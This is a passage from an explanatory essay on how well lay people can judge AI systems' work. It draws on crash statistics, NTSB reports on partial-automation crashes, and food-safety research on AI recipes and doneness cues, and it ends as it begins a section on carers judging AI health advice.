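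The annotators weren't necessarily right, because the two groups were answering different questions. Waymo's raters judged whether a path was good, while FluidTest's annotators looked for anything worse than the reference, including dangers that might arise later. An acceptable path can fail that test if the reference car was unusually cautious. By this strict standard, Poutine's paths added a threat in 65% of scenes, and paths from RAP, a rival planner, did so in 51%. Neither team compared its labels with crashes or near misses, so it's unclear which group's labels better predict harm.

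### Feeling safe and being safe

People's sense of safety reflects some real differences in driving. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, had 50 people watch simulated drives on a screen and through a virtual-reality headset. The testing software failed any drive in which the car left its lane. Participants rated those drives as less safe than the others, and less safe still when there were obstacles. In that respect they judged better than the software, which ignores what a car might hit when it leaves its lane. The software can also pass a car that runs a red light, provided it stays in lane.

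But participants also felt safer when they could control the car's speed from a keyboard, even though the car still steered itself and could still crash. This feeling had some basis, since slowing the car may prevent some accidents, but it reflected their own role as well as the car's driving. Most participants came from academic computer science, so other drivers may react differently.

A car's explanations of its driving can also change passengers' opinion of how well it drives. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car explained each maneuver aloud and on its dashboard. Everyone saw each drive three times, with identical driving but different explanations. When the explanation was right ("Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road"), participants rated their confidence in the car's driving ability at 5.16 out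 of 10. The rating fell to 3.68 when the car gave the wrong reason, and to 2.84 when it also named the wrong maneuver.

A passenger has some reason to rate the driving lower when the car's explanation is wrong. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist, it may not be detecting what is on the road properly, and she can't know whether the same software produces the explanations and the driving. But the lower scores were still wrong as ratings of the driving she had just watched. Judging the driving by itself is also harder than it sounds. Kaufman and colleagues designed all 27 of their scenarios to show correct, lawful driving, but had to drop three during the analysis because the car had broken the speed limit, crossed the center line or failed to yield properly.

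Engineers' measures of safety can conflict as well. In *Implementation of Road Safety Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, del Re and Olaverri-Monreal (2022) analyzed 1,546 lane changes that followed an overtaking maneuver on German highways. Drivers who moved in ahead of the slower car left about 17 m on average, while drivers who pulled out behind the faster car left about 11 m. The faster car was in front in both cases, so drivers seem to want more room when the other car is behind them. Both gaps amount to well under one second of travel, which engineers often treat as dangerous. By a second standard measure, whether the cars would collide if both braked hard, the same gaps were safe on average because the car in front was pulling away. The study included no survey of drivers, so how safe they felt can only be inferred from the gaps they accepted.

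### Why rides can't reveal a crash rate

Even a passenger who judged every maneuver perfectly couldn't tell from her own rides how often the car crashes. Suppose that a car has serious failures at a constant rate of λ per mile, independently of one another. The chance that it covers n miles without one is e^(−λn). After a clean run, the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is the one at which a run that long would stay clean only 5% of the time:

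e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

By the statistical rule of three, someone has to drive a car about 3 million miles without a failure to show that it fails less than once per million miles. The average American driver, at 13,735 miles a year, would need about 218 years to drive that far.

Deaths are rarer still, and Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that automated cars would have to cover 275 million miles without one to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers in the United States. The calculation assumes that the car stays the same. A software update can change the failure rate, which makes the earlier miles weaker evidence about the updated car.

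The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The table applies the formula above to these real rates to make the passenger's problem clearer.

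| Distance | Chance of no crash at the human rate | Chance of no crash at Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 13,735 miles (an average year's driving) | 94.6% | 98.3% |
| 100,000 miles | 66.6% | 88.0% |
| 1 million miles | 1.7% | 27.8% |

After 1,000 miles without a crash, a passenger knows almost nothing about which of the two rates applies to her car, and after a crash-free year she knows only slightly more. Waiting for a crash-free record isn't a good test even for a company. A car would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show that its crash rate is lower than the human rate, and a car as safe as Waymo's would have only a 39% chance of doing so. Safety analysts therefore count crashes over many millions of miles and compare the rates.

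A passenger couldn't tell from riding in a Waymo that its crash rate differs between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

### Visible blunders and a good record

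By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company found that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes an announcement that puts the difference at 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

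Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends heavily on which human drivers it chose for comparison. The IIHS study is a useful check because it was done without Waymo and also found a large advantage. Its 68% can't be compared directly with Waymo's 82%, since the two analyses cover different miles and Waymo counted only crashes with injuries. Outsiders also have trouble checking such figures. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, points out that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated cars than for human drivers.

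The public mostly hears about incidents like those that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Several cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

Anyone with a license can see that those cars did something wrong, and the crash record doesn't make them mistaken. An average over 270 million mostly uneventful miles is weak evidence of how the cars behave in freeway construction zones, where a mistake at high speed could kill road workers. The regulators had good reason to act before someone got hurt. People would be wrong only if they concluded from such incidents that the cars crash more often than human drivers overall, because a video of a robotaxi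 among traffic cones doesn't show how many crashes the cars avoided.

### Judging the car and judging the driver

People may also hold a machine to a different standard when they know exactly what happened. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) tested this on 967 judges in the United States and Canada, nearly all of them trial judges. Judges assign fault professionally but are not experts in vehicle safety.

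In the first experiment, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian as she glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had interfered with the driver's vision in one version and the self-driving car's sensors in the other. The judges who read about the self-driving taxi also learned that such cars have accident rates similar to those of human drivers. On average, they assigned 52% of the fault to the taxi, while the judges who read about a human driver assigned 43%. This difference could determine whether she received damages, because in the states where these judges sat, a pedestrian who bears more than half the fault gets nothing. She would have received some damages under the fault assigned by 67% of the judges in the self-driving version and 51% in the human-driver version.

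The judges also varied the fault they assigned to human drivers. In Minnesota and Texas, where the driver had a name, they assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. The difference in fault between Bonnie and the self-driving car was not statistically significant.

Rachlinski and Wistrich attribute their results to bias, but they also suggest how the judges might defend the verdict on fault. A person can miss a pedestrian through a moment's inattention, whereas a self-driving car may fail because a team of engineers didn't test it properly. The same defect could be in every car that runs the software, which is a reasonable concern.

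That defense is weaker for the second experiment, in which the taxi company had already accepted full liability. The other 436 judges only had to decide how much the pedestrian should receive for pain and suffering, and about a fifth of them didn't name a sum. Her injuries were the same in both versions, but the average award was $330,000 when the car had driven itself and $256,000 when a person had been driving. The median was $100,000 in both. Part of the difference came from judges who awarded her nothing: 13% of those who named a sum in the human-driver version and 6% in the self-driving one.

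## Why do capable drivers often fail to supervise a car that drives itself?

A good driver who owns a car that steers itself can become a poor supervisor because she may go for weeks without having to make a decision about its driving. A person who rates recorded driving, by contrast, knows that she has to make a decision about every clip.

Partial automation (Level 2) steers the car and controls its speed, but a licensed driver must watch the road at all times and take over when the system fails. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered it, according to IIHS (2024), so it is probably the largest case of lay people supervising an AI in real time.

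Manufacturers expect some of the failures that drivers have to catch. Above 65 mph, the adaptive cruise control in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way so that the car wouldn't brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limitation, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

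The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in industry long before such cars existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating a process may increase the problems with its human operator rather than remove them. Designers usually left operators responsible for abnormal conditions. To deal with those, operators have to know how the process behaves, which they learn mainly by running it, and what it is doing at that moment, which takes time to work out. Automation gives them less practice at running the process and less reason to keep track of it.

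### Rare errors are easy to miss

Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analyzed five experiments with licensed drivers. The drivers watched third-of-a-second clips of real roads and said whether each showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Most of the experiments had two sessions, one with hazards in half the clips and one with hazards in 4%. Drivers were about twice as likely to miss a hazard when hazards were rare. When drivers learned after each clip whether they had been right, this was true even of the hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. The NTSB notes that in an experiment where only 1% of clips contained a hazard, drivers missed 57% of the hazards.

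The clips came at random from the same collection in both sessions, so the drivers' skill can't explain the difference. The drivers had become less willing to call something a hazard when hazards were rare. A rating task is like the session with frequent hazards, because developers choose clips in which something happens, as Waymo did for its test scenes. The drive home is like the other session, but with even rarer hazards. A driver may therefore recognize an error on video but miss the same error on the road.

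Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to solve it. The researchers told half of the participants in the 1% experiment about the effect beforehand. This made no difference, although with 16 people in each group they could have missed a modest benefit. Expertise may not help much either, since researchers have found the same effect in searches of medical images and airport baggage.

A driver usually has more than a third of a second to see a hazard, so the miss rates don't apply to real roads.

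### Boredom and habit

Watching for something rare is also hard to keep up. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm had to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. The blog post *Ironies of automation* (2020) applies this passage to self-driving cars.

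Drivers also look away on much shorter trips, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) studied 29 people around Boston, who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. After about 90 minutes of individual training, they could use the car's partial automation system, Pilot Assist, as they liked. Trips included only 13 minutes of highway driving on average. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study without being asked, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version.

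An earlier manuscript of the study, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the share of highway time that drivers spent on distractions such as using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
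| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were at first more careful with Pilot Assist than without it. In the last two weeks, they spent more than three times as much of their time distracted. Group C had no careful phase. Its members drove more and used the system more, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasized its limits. Because the groups differed in so many ways, it's impossible to tell how much the software mattered.

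The figures for groups A and B are also uncertain. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and almost all of the distraction was eating, grooming or similar activities rather than using screens. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant. The researchers measured distraction, not missed hazards. But the pattern is what one would expect from people who check a new system, find that it works and stop checking. That is a reasonable way to learn about most machines, but it fails here because four weeks is far too short a time to encounter a rare, serious error.

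Drivers might also switch the system on because they already want to eat or send a message, in which case automation doesn't cause all the extra distraction. A much larger study, with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, should help settle this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes the study's design but reports no results. The researchers plan to use data from more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, to compare distraction and drowsiness when the system is on and when it is available but off. They will also examine whether drivers turn it on when they are getting sleepy or planning to do something else.

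### Taking over too late

A driver who has looked away needs time to see the problem, understand it and act. One night in February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph and the Honda was in view for about 1,300 feet, so the Ford's driver had about 12 seconds to respond.

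The distance needed to stop is roughly

v × (t + 0.2) + v² / 2g,

where v is the speed, t is the driver's response time, 0.2 seconds is the time the brakes take to reach full force, and g is 32 feet per second squared, about the hardest that such a car can brake on a dry road. For the response time, the NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances of less than 1.1 seconds. At 2 seconds, the Ford needed about 430 feet, so its driver had to notice the Honda at least 4 seconds before impact. He may have needed longer, because the people in the simulator were driving manually. On the other hand, swerving takes less room than stopping, and the driver ahead of him had avoided the Honda by changing lanes.

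He therefore had about 8 seconds to notice the Honda and still stop. For roughly the first half of that time, he was looking away. The car's driver-monitoring camera triggered an alert 8 seconds before impact because he hadn't looked at the road for at least 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds, he looked at the road for a total of about 1 second. He spent most of the rest looking at the console, where he was following directions to a charging station. His last glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds, and he never braked or steered.

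Better knowledge of driving or of the car probably wouldn't have saved him. The NTSB found evidence that he understood what the system could and couldn't do, and it cited distraction and overreliance on the automation as causes.

Looking toward the road isn't enough either. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars and killed their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking ahead for the final 5 seconds, but an image from the same camera shows what looks like a phone in her hand, held where she could look at it while facing forward. Other causes were her speed, about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and her blood alcohol, which the NTSB estimated at roughly twice the legal limit.

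An alarm can recover some of the lost time, but a driver still has to decide whether it is right. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people who heard a warning responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard, and in 1.67 seconds when only half did. The experiments differed in other ways, so the lower hazard rate may not explain the whole gap. At 70 mph, a car would travel about 140 feet in the extra 1.4 seconds.

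### When the driver makes things worse

Sometimes the driver's intervention is the problem. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a person inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a partial automation system despite its name. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, states that he overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit when it crashed.

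Fortune (2026) reported that the driver had told police the self-driving software was on. That is compatible with the data, since he had switched the system on and then overridden it. The preliminary report doesn't explain why he pressed the pedal or give a probable cause.

Mistaken interventions that end safely are much harder to find, because nobody learns what the car would have done by itself.

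### What regulators know in late 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates car safety, has two open investigations of FSD. One concerns the failure that worried Bainbridge, an alarm that doesn't work. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that conditions such as glare were impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine.

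NHTSA wrote in a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known that the car was in conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who sees fog or glare still can't tell how badly it affects the cameras.

NHTSA opened the other investigation in October 2025 after more than 50 reports of traffic violations by cars using FSD, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The House Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote to the transportation secretary in September 2026 after NBC News identified 43 videos of people who appeared to be asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Tesla says its systems require fully attentive drivers. In November, Hill and Parkinson reported three more fatal crashes in which federal filings list FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler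 system, as engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

These cases show that people fail as supervisors, but not how often. The number of crash reports depends heavily on how manufacturers hear about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, while Tesla's cars automatically transmit data that reveal many crashes. By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total for partial automation, and the NTSB doubts that differences in the systems explain such a large gap. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing the miles driven with each system. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode.

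### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Comparing similar cars with and without partial automation avoids some of these problems. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an affiliate of IIHS, examined insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019. Claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. Adding partial automation did not reduce claims further. A study of older BMWs also found no significant extra benefit. The claims data don't show whether drivers had the system switched on, and they include many low-speed collisions that the system was unlikely to prevent.

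Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police-reported crashes. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features, while those with only warnings and emergency braking had 49% fewer. The additional reduction may not have come from partial automation, because it was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

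These findings provide little evidence that the automation has a benefit, but they don't show that it causes harm. Crashes caused by inattention could offset those the automation prevents, or drivers might use it too seldom to affect the total number of crashes. Newer systems may also perform differently.

### Keeping drivers involved

Designers can try to keep the driver involved instead of just warning her to concentrate. One option is shared steering, which lets her adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 regular users of partial automation. Ford and Nissan systems allowed shared steering, while those from General Motors and Tesla stopped steering when the driver steered.

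The owners watched video of their type of car overtaking a pickup with a trailer. Compared with the other owners, those with shared steering were 40% less likely to answer that they would stay hands-free when the trailer was close to their lane but steady, and 48% less likely when it had been weaving. One plausible reason is that drivers hesitate to steer if they then have to reactivate the system every time.

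These are large differences, but they concern what people said they would do after a video had drawn their attention to a dangerous trailer. A driver looking at a navigation screen wouldn't have noticed the trailer. People also chose their own cars, so Ford and Nissan owners may have been more cautious to begin with. The Mach-E's system in San Antonio and Philadelphia already allowed shared steering, which can't help a driver who doesn't know she needs to steer.

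Better monitoring might have helped those drivers more. Ford's system alerted drivers after they had looked away for 5 seconds, but even a brief glance at the road restarted the count. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish a driver who is watching the road from one who is looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

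## Can home cooks judge an AI's recipes and cooking?

A home cook who follows an AI's recipe has some advantages over the driver of a self-steering car. She can read the whole recipe before she starts, makes small decisions throughout, and eats the result soon afterwards. Most people also have years of practice at judging meals. But a meal that tastes good can still make people ill, and cooks learn very little about bacteria from judging flavor.

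### Taste

The person eating a dish decides whether it tastes good, and experts may prefer something different. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, analyzed 17 blind tastings in the United States, in which 506 volunteers gave about 6,000 ratings to 523 wines that cost from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. About 12% of the volunteers had some wine training, such as a sommelier course. If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the study's model predicts that untrained tasters will rate it four points lower on a 100-point scale, and trained tasters seven points higher.

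These differences are small. Price and training together explained about half a percent of the variation in ratings, and the trained tasters' preference for expensive wine could be due to chance. Still, a company that hired only sommeliers to rate an AI's wine suggestions might recommend bottles that its customers enjoy a little less.

Most people don't notice some of the differences that experts value. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Weil, who gave people three glasses of wine. Two held the same wine, and the third held a vintage that a famous critic had rated much better or worse. People picked out the odd glass 41% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Those who succeeded were about as likely to prefer the lower-rated vintage as the higher-rated one.

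There is less evidence on what chefs think of AI recipes. In *Rise of the chatbot cook*, the journalist Patricia Clarke describes testing ChatGPT's recipes for a day in October 2025 with Georgina Hayden, a professional recipe developer. Hayden could tell from the ingredients that a chicken dish with honey and cinnamon would probably be too sweet. When the chicken came out of the oven, Clarke was ready to eat, but Hayden thought it looked anemic and put it back for another 15 minutes. Clarke then agreed it looked better.

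One tray of chicken proves little, but unlike in the wine example, Clarke shared the expert's preference as soon as she saw the browner chicken. Someone who cooks the recipe once and likes it doesn't get to make that comparison. So a chef can be useful for finding possible improvements, even if ordinary eaters should decide whether they are better.

### Texture, steps, cost and allergens

Texture is nearly as easy to judge as taste. Anyone can tell that a cake is dense, though it may take a baker to work out whether the cause was too much flour or a cool oven.

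An experienced cook can also find many faults just by reading a recipe, such as three eggs that are listed but never used, or ten minutes allowed for a potato that needs an hour. Chatbots can be good at diagnosing recipes too. When Hayden asked ChatGPT why her cookies tasted eggy, it suggested less egg white and a higher proportion of brown sugar. This worked, which both impressed and annoyed her.

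People who have never cooked need recipes most and are least able to check them. The philosopher Andrea Borghini told Clarke that his 83-year-old father had learned to cook only after Borghini's mother died, and now relies on Meta's chatbot. A beginner like him may not discover a bad step until the sauce fails to thicken, but he still finds out quickly and usually loses no more than a dinner.

A home cook can often estimate the cost of a recipe better than a chatbot can, because she knows what her local shop charges and what she already has in the cupboard. She can then check her estimate against the receipt.

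Allergens are harder to judge because they can be hidden in other ingredients. A cook can look for peanuts in a list of ingredients, but she also has to know that soy sauce usually contains wheat and Worcestershire sauce usually contains anchovies. The parent of an allergic child may know this better than many chefs, while someone cooking for an allergic guest for the first time may not know it. Even the parent can't tell from a recipe whether a particular brand of chocolate picked up traces of nuts in the factory. A severe reaction can start within minutes, but it is too dangerous to rely on as feedback.

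### Meat that looks done

Many cooks check a burger by cutting it open and looking for pink. This makes some sense, because heat turns red beef pink and then brown. But the pigment in raw beef also turns brown when the meat has been in the fridge too long or exposed to too much air. A burger made from that meat can look well done long before the heat has killed the bacteria.

The US Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) tells people to cook ground beef to 160°F (71°C). That temperature kills *E. coli* O157:H7, a bacterium that can cause kidney failure in young children. According to FSIS's *Color of Cooked Ground Beef as It Relates to Doneness*, some patties look well done at 131°F. In the agency's own study, more than a quarter of the fresh patties turned brown before they reached 160°F.

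Some lean patties, by contrast, stay pink above 160°F. A cook who relies on color will therefore serve some unsafe burgers and dry out some safe ones. In lens model terms, color is a poor cue in the range that matters most. Researchers found that patties cooked to 150°F looked the same as patties cooked to 160°F, so a chef would not have been able to tell them apart by sight either.

Experts used to give the wrong advice too. Until June 1997, FSIS told people without a thermometer to cook patties until the center and the juices were no longer pink. A home cook who learned that rule from her parents might now mark down an AI for correctly telling her that a burger at 160°F is safe even if it's pink.

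Cooks have similar trouble with chicken. In *Cooking chicken at home* (2020), Langsrud, Sørheim and colleagues filmed people cooking chicken in 75 households in five European countries. Forty judged the time from experience, 33 looked at the color inside, and most combined several methods. Only one person used a thermometer. In a survey of 3,969 households, about half reported checking the color inside and 7% using a thermometer.

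The team then injected chicken fillets with *Salmonella* and *Campylobacter*, two common causes of food poisoning, and fried them to different temperatures. The meat had changed color before its center reached 60°C (140°F), when more than one in 1,000 bacteria were still alive, compared with the team's target of one in 100,000. Prodding the meat probably wouldn't help, because fillets at 55°C and 70°C took nearly the same force to cut. The flesh turned from glossy to coarse and fibrous as it approached 70°C, which might be a better sign, but the study didn't test whether cooks can use it safely.

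Most chicken from a shop carries far fewer bacteria than these fillets did, and the team included an unusually heat-resistant strain of *Salmonella*, so a normal dinner is safer than the experiment. In two American studies that Langsrud and colleagues cite, about 40% and 24% of participants undercooked their chicken. Only about 5% of European chicken samples contain *Salmonella*, although 37.5% contain *Campylobacter*. People who undercook a fillet will therefore often not get sick, which makes the habit harder to correct.

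### Garlic in oil

A cook may have no cue that food could cause botulism, whereas with undercooked meat she has one, though it is misleading. If an AI tells her to cover raw garlic cloves with olive oil and leave the jar on the counter for two weeks, the advice will sound harmless, and the oil will probably smell delicious even if it contains botulinum toxin.

Spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, a bacterium common in soil, can survive on garlic cloves. They grow where there is little oxygen or acid, and oil keeps air away from garlic, which isn't very acidic. At room temperature the bacteria can then make a toxin that causes paralysis, sometimes without changing the food's look, smell or taste. Even a small taste can be dangerous, so a cook can't safely check garlic in oil by tasting it, as she usually would with food.

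Home-canned green beans can also cause botulism. Boiling water doesn't get hot enough to kill the spores, so the beans need a pressure canner. Tomatoes with added lemon juice are acidic enough for a boiling-water bath, and a cook who has canned them that way for years could easily accept an AI's instructions to can beans the same way.

A food microbiologist couldn't taste the toxin either, but she could reject the recipe after reading it because she knows which combinations of acidity, temperature and time are safe.

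### What restaurant reviews reveal

Restaurant customers judge food that someone else cooked in a kitchen they mostly can't see. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013) tested how well their online reviews predict hygiene inspections. The researchers matched about 152,000 Yelp reviews of Seattle restaurants with about 13,000 inspections, and trained a model to tell restaurants with the worst violations from those with none. The model was right 82.7% of the time when it used the words in the reviews, and 57.5% of the time when it used only the average star rating. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

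The star rating, the closest thing here to a thumbs-up for a recipe, revealed very little about hygiene. The words in the reviews looked much more useful, but that may have been because of how the team chose its data, which Altenburger and Ho (2019) examined in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?* The data covered only 612 inspections, half with extremely bad scores and half with perfect ones. The perfect half came from the top of a sorted list, so it included many repeat inspections of the same restaurants. A model could do well by learning words that identified those restaurants, such as "Chipotle".

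When Altenburger and Ho drew the clean restaurants at random, the accuracy of predictions based on review words fell to 69%, slightly below the 71% for predictions based on a restaurant's past inspections. On the full set of inspections, with both groups weighted equally, the figures were 62% and 67%. The reviews still contained some information, but adding them to a restaurant's inspection history, location and cuisine didn't significantly improve predictions.

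An overall hygiene score also mixes what customers can notice with what they can't. Farronato and Zervas (2024), in *Consumer Reviews and Regulation*, separated the two using reviews and inspections from New York. Negative reviews used the word "roach" more often before inspectors found cockroaches, and words such as "nauseous" and "poison" more often before inspectors found food at unsafe temperatures. Reviews gave much less information about the upkeep of the building or about workers' hygiene, such as handwashing, which customers usually can't see.

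Even the better signals were weak. Farronato and Zervas's models ranked a restaurant with a given violation above one without it 51% to 68% of the time, depending on the violation, where chance is 50%. The inspectors weren't perfectly consistent, and their scores bunched suspiciously at 13 points, the worst score that still earns an A.

### Glue on pizza and more believable mistakes

In May 2024, Google's AI Overview, which answers search queries, suggested adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick. Clarke recalls that it also told one person to eat a small rock every day and another that petrol could make spaghetti spicy. Readers don't need to be good cooks to reject this advice. These answers became famous because readers could see they were absurd. People don't share screenshots of mistakes they believe, so the famous answers are a poor sample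 of an AI's mistakes.

More recent errors can be harder to see. Hamlett (2026), in *Can Chatbots Develop Food-Safety Programs?*, asked ChatGPT to draft a supply-chain checklist, a pest-control program and an internal audit program for food businesses. The drafts saved time but contained enough inaccuracies to need careful checking. A new business owner who asks for such a document because she doesn't know how to write one will have trouble checking it.

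An AI can repeat dangerous cooking instructions that people have already published. *Food Safety Information in Produce Washing and Cooking Doneness Videos on TikTok* (Achireko and Young, 2026) found advice that conflicted with government guidance in 76 of 100 videos. Katrina Levine of North Carolina State University and her colleagues examined 1,749 cookbook recipes, of which 1,497 contained raw animal products that call for a thermometer, according to Food Poisoning Bulletin. The student newspaper Technician reports that many cookbooks instead told readers to use subjective signs that don't guarantee a safe temperature. A similar study 25 years earlier had found much the same, according to NC State University.

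A chatbot trained on recipes like these could easily repeat the instruction to cook chicken "until the juices run clear". A reader who grew up with the same cookbooks would probably find that reassuring. None of these studies checked chatbots' recipes in the same way, so they can't show how safe an AI's advice is compared with a cookbook's.

### One recipe, line by line

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot for a burger dinner for four and mentions that one guest is allergic to sesame. The recipe was invented for this example and has more faults than a good chatbot would likely produce at once, but it shows when a cook might find each fault.

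| Line in the recipe | What is wrong | When Marta would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Feeds four for under $5" | The beef alone costs more | Before cooking |
| "Stir two tablespoons of tahini into the slaw" | Tahini is sesame paste | Before cooking if she knows this, otherwise at the table when her guest reacts |
| "Caramelize the onions for 8 minutes" | They need more like 45 | Before cooking if she has done it before, otherwise at the stove |
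| "Mix two tablespoons of salt into a pound of beef" | This is several times too much | Before cooking, or at the first bite |
| "Fry the patties until no pink remains" | The center may be below 160°F | Days later if someone falls ill, otherwise never |
| "Cover the spare garlic with oil and keep it on the counter for two weeks" | The jar may come to contain botulinum toxin | Days later if someone falls ill, otherwise never |
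| "About 450 calories per serving" | The total leaves out the oil and dressing | Never, unless she adds it up herself |

Marta would probably know about the first four faults by the end of dinner. If the chatbot had avoided them, she might give the recipe five stars that evening, when the garlic had been in its jar for only a few hours.

If Marta got sick, she might not trace the illness to the right line of the recipe either. Symptoms from *E. coli* O157:H7 usually start three or four days after the meal, and by then she would have eaten many other things. A food-safety specialist could find the problems with the patties and the garlic in a minute by reading the recipe, but would be no better than Marta at noticing the salt and wouldn't know whether Marta's family likes slaw.

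### When a machine does the cooking

Marta would have less evidence to judge by if a robot cooked the burgers itself. The cooks Langsrud and colleagues filmed smelled the chicken, listened to it fry and felt it change as they moved it around the pan, although many couldn't explain what they were sensing. Like a restaurant customer, Marta would miss those cues if she saw only the finished plate. She could tell whether the burger was dry, but not whether the robot had chopped the cabbage on the board where it had shaped the raw beef.

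A robot could also measure the temperature of every patty and show her the readings, which would give her better evidence than she gets from her own cooking. She would still have to trust that it had put the probe in the coldest part of the meat.

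## Can parents, carers and patients judge an AI's care and health advice?

A carer judges advice on behalf of someone who may be too young or too ill to say how it worked. Suppose Rosa looks after her husband, who has dementia. One day he is much more confused than usual and refuses his bath, so she asks a chatbot what to do. It suggests warming the room, playing music he likes and trying again later. Rosa can judge these suggestions better than a doctor who has never met him. She knows that he hates the radio but calms down when she hums, and she will soon see whether he gets into the bath.

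The advice still has a serious fault. Sudden confusion in a person with dementia can be a sign of an infection or a bad reaction to a drug, so he needs to see a doctor promptly. Rosa had the most useful clue, since only someone who knows him can tell he is worse than he was on Monday. But she may think his dementia caused the change, and if humming gets him into the bath, she will probably think the chatbot helped.

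Rosa knows the person's habits and moods and what comforts him. She may lack clinical knowledge, such as safe doses and the warning signs of an infection. Care advice often requires both kinds of knowledge.

### What families can see and feel

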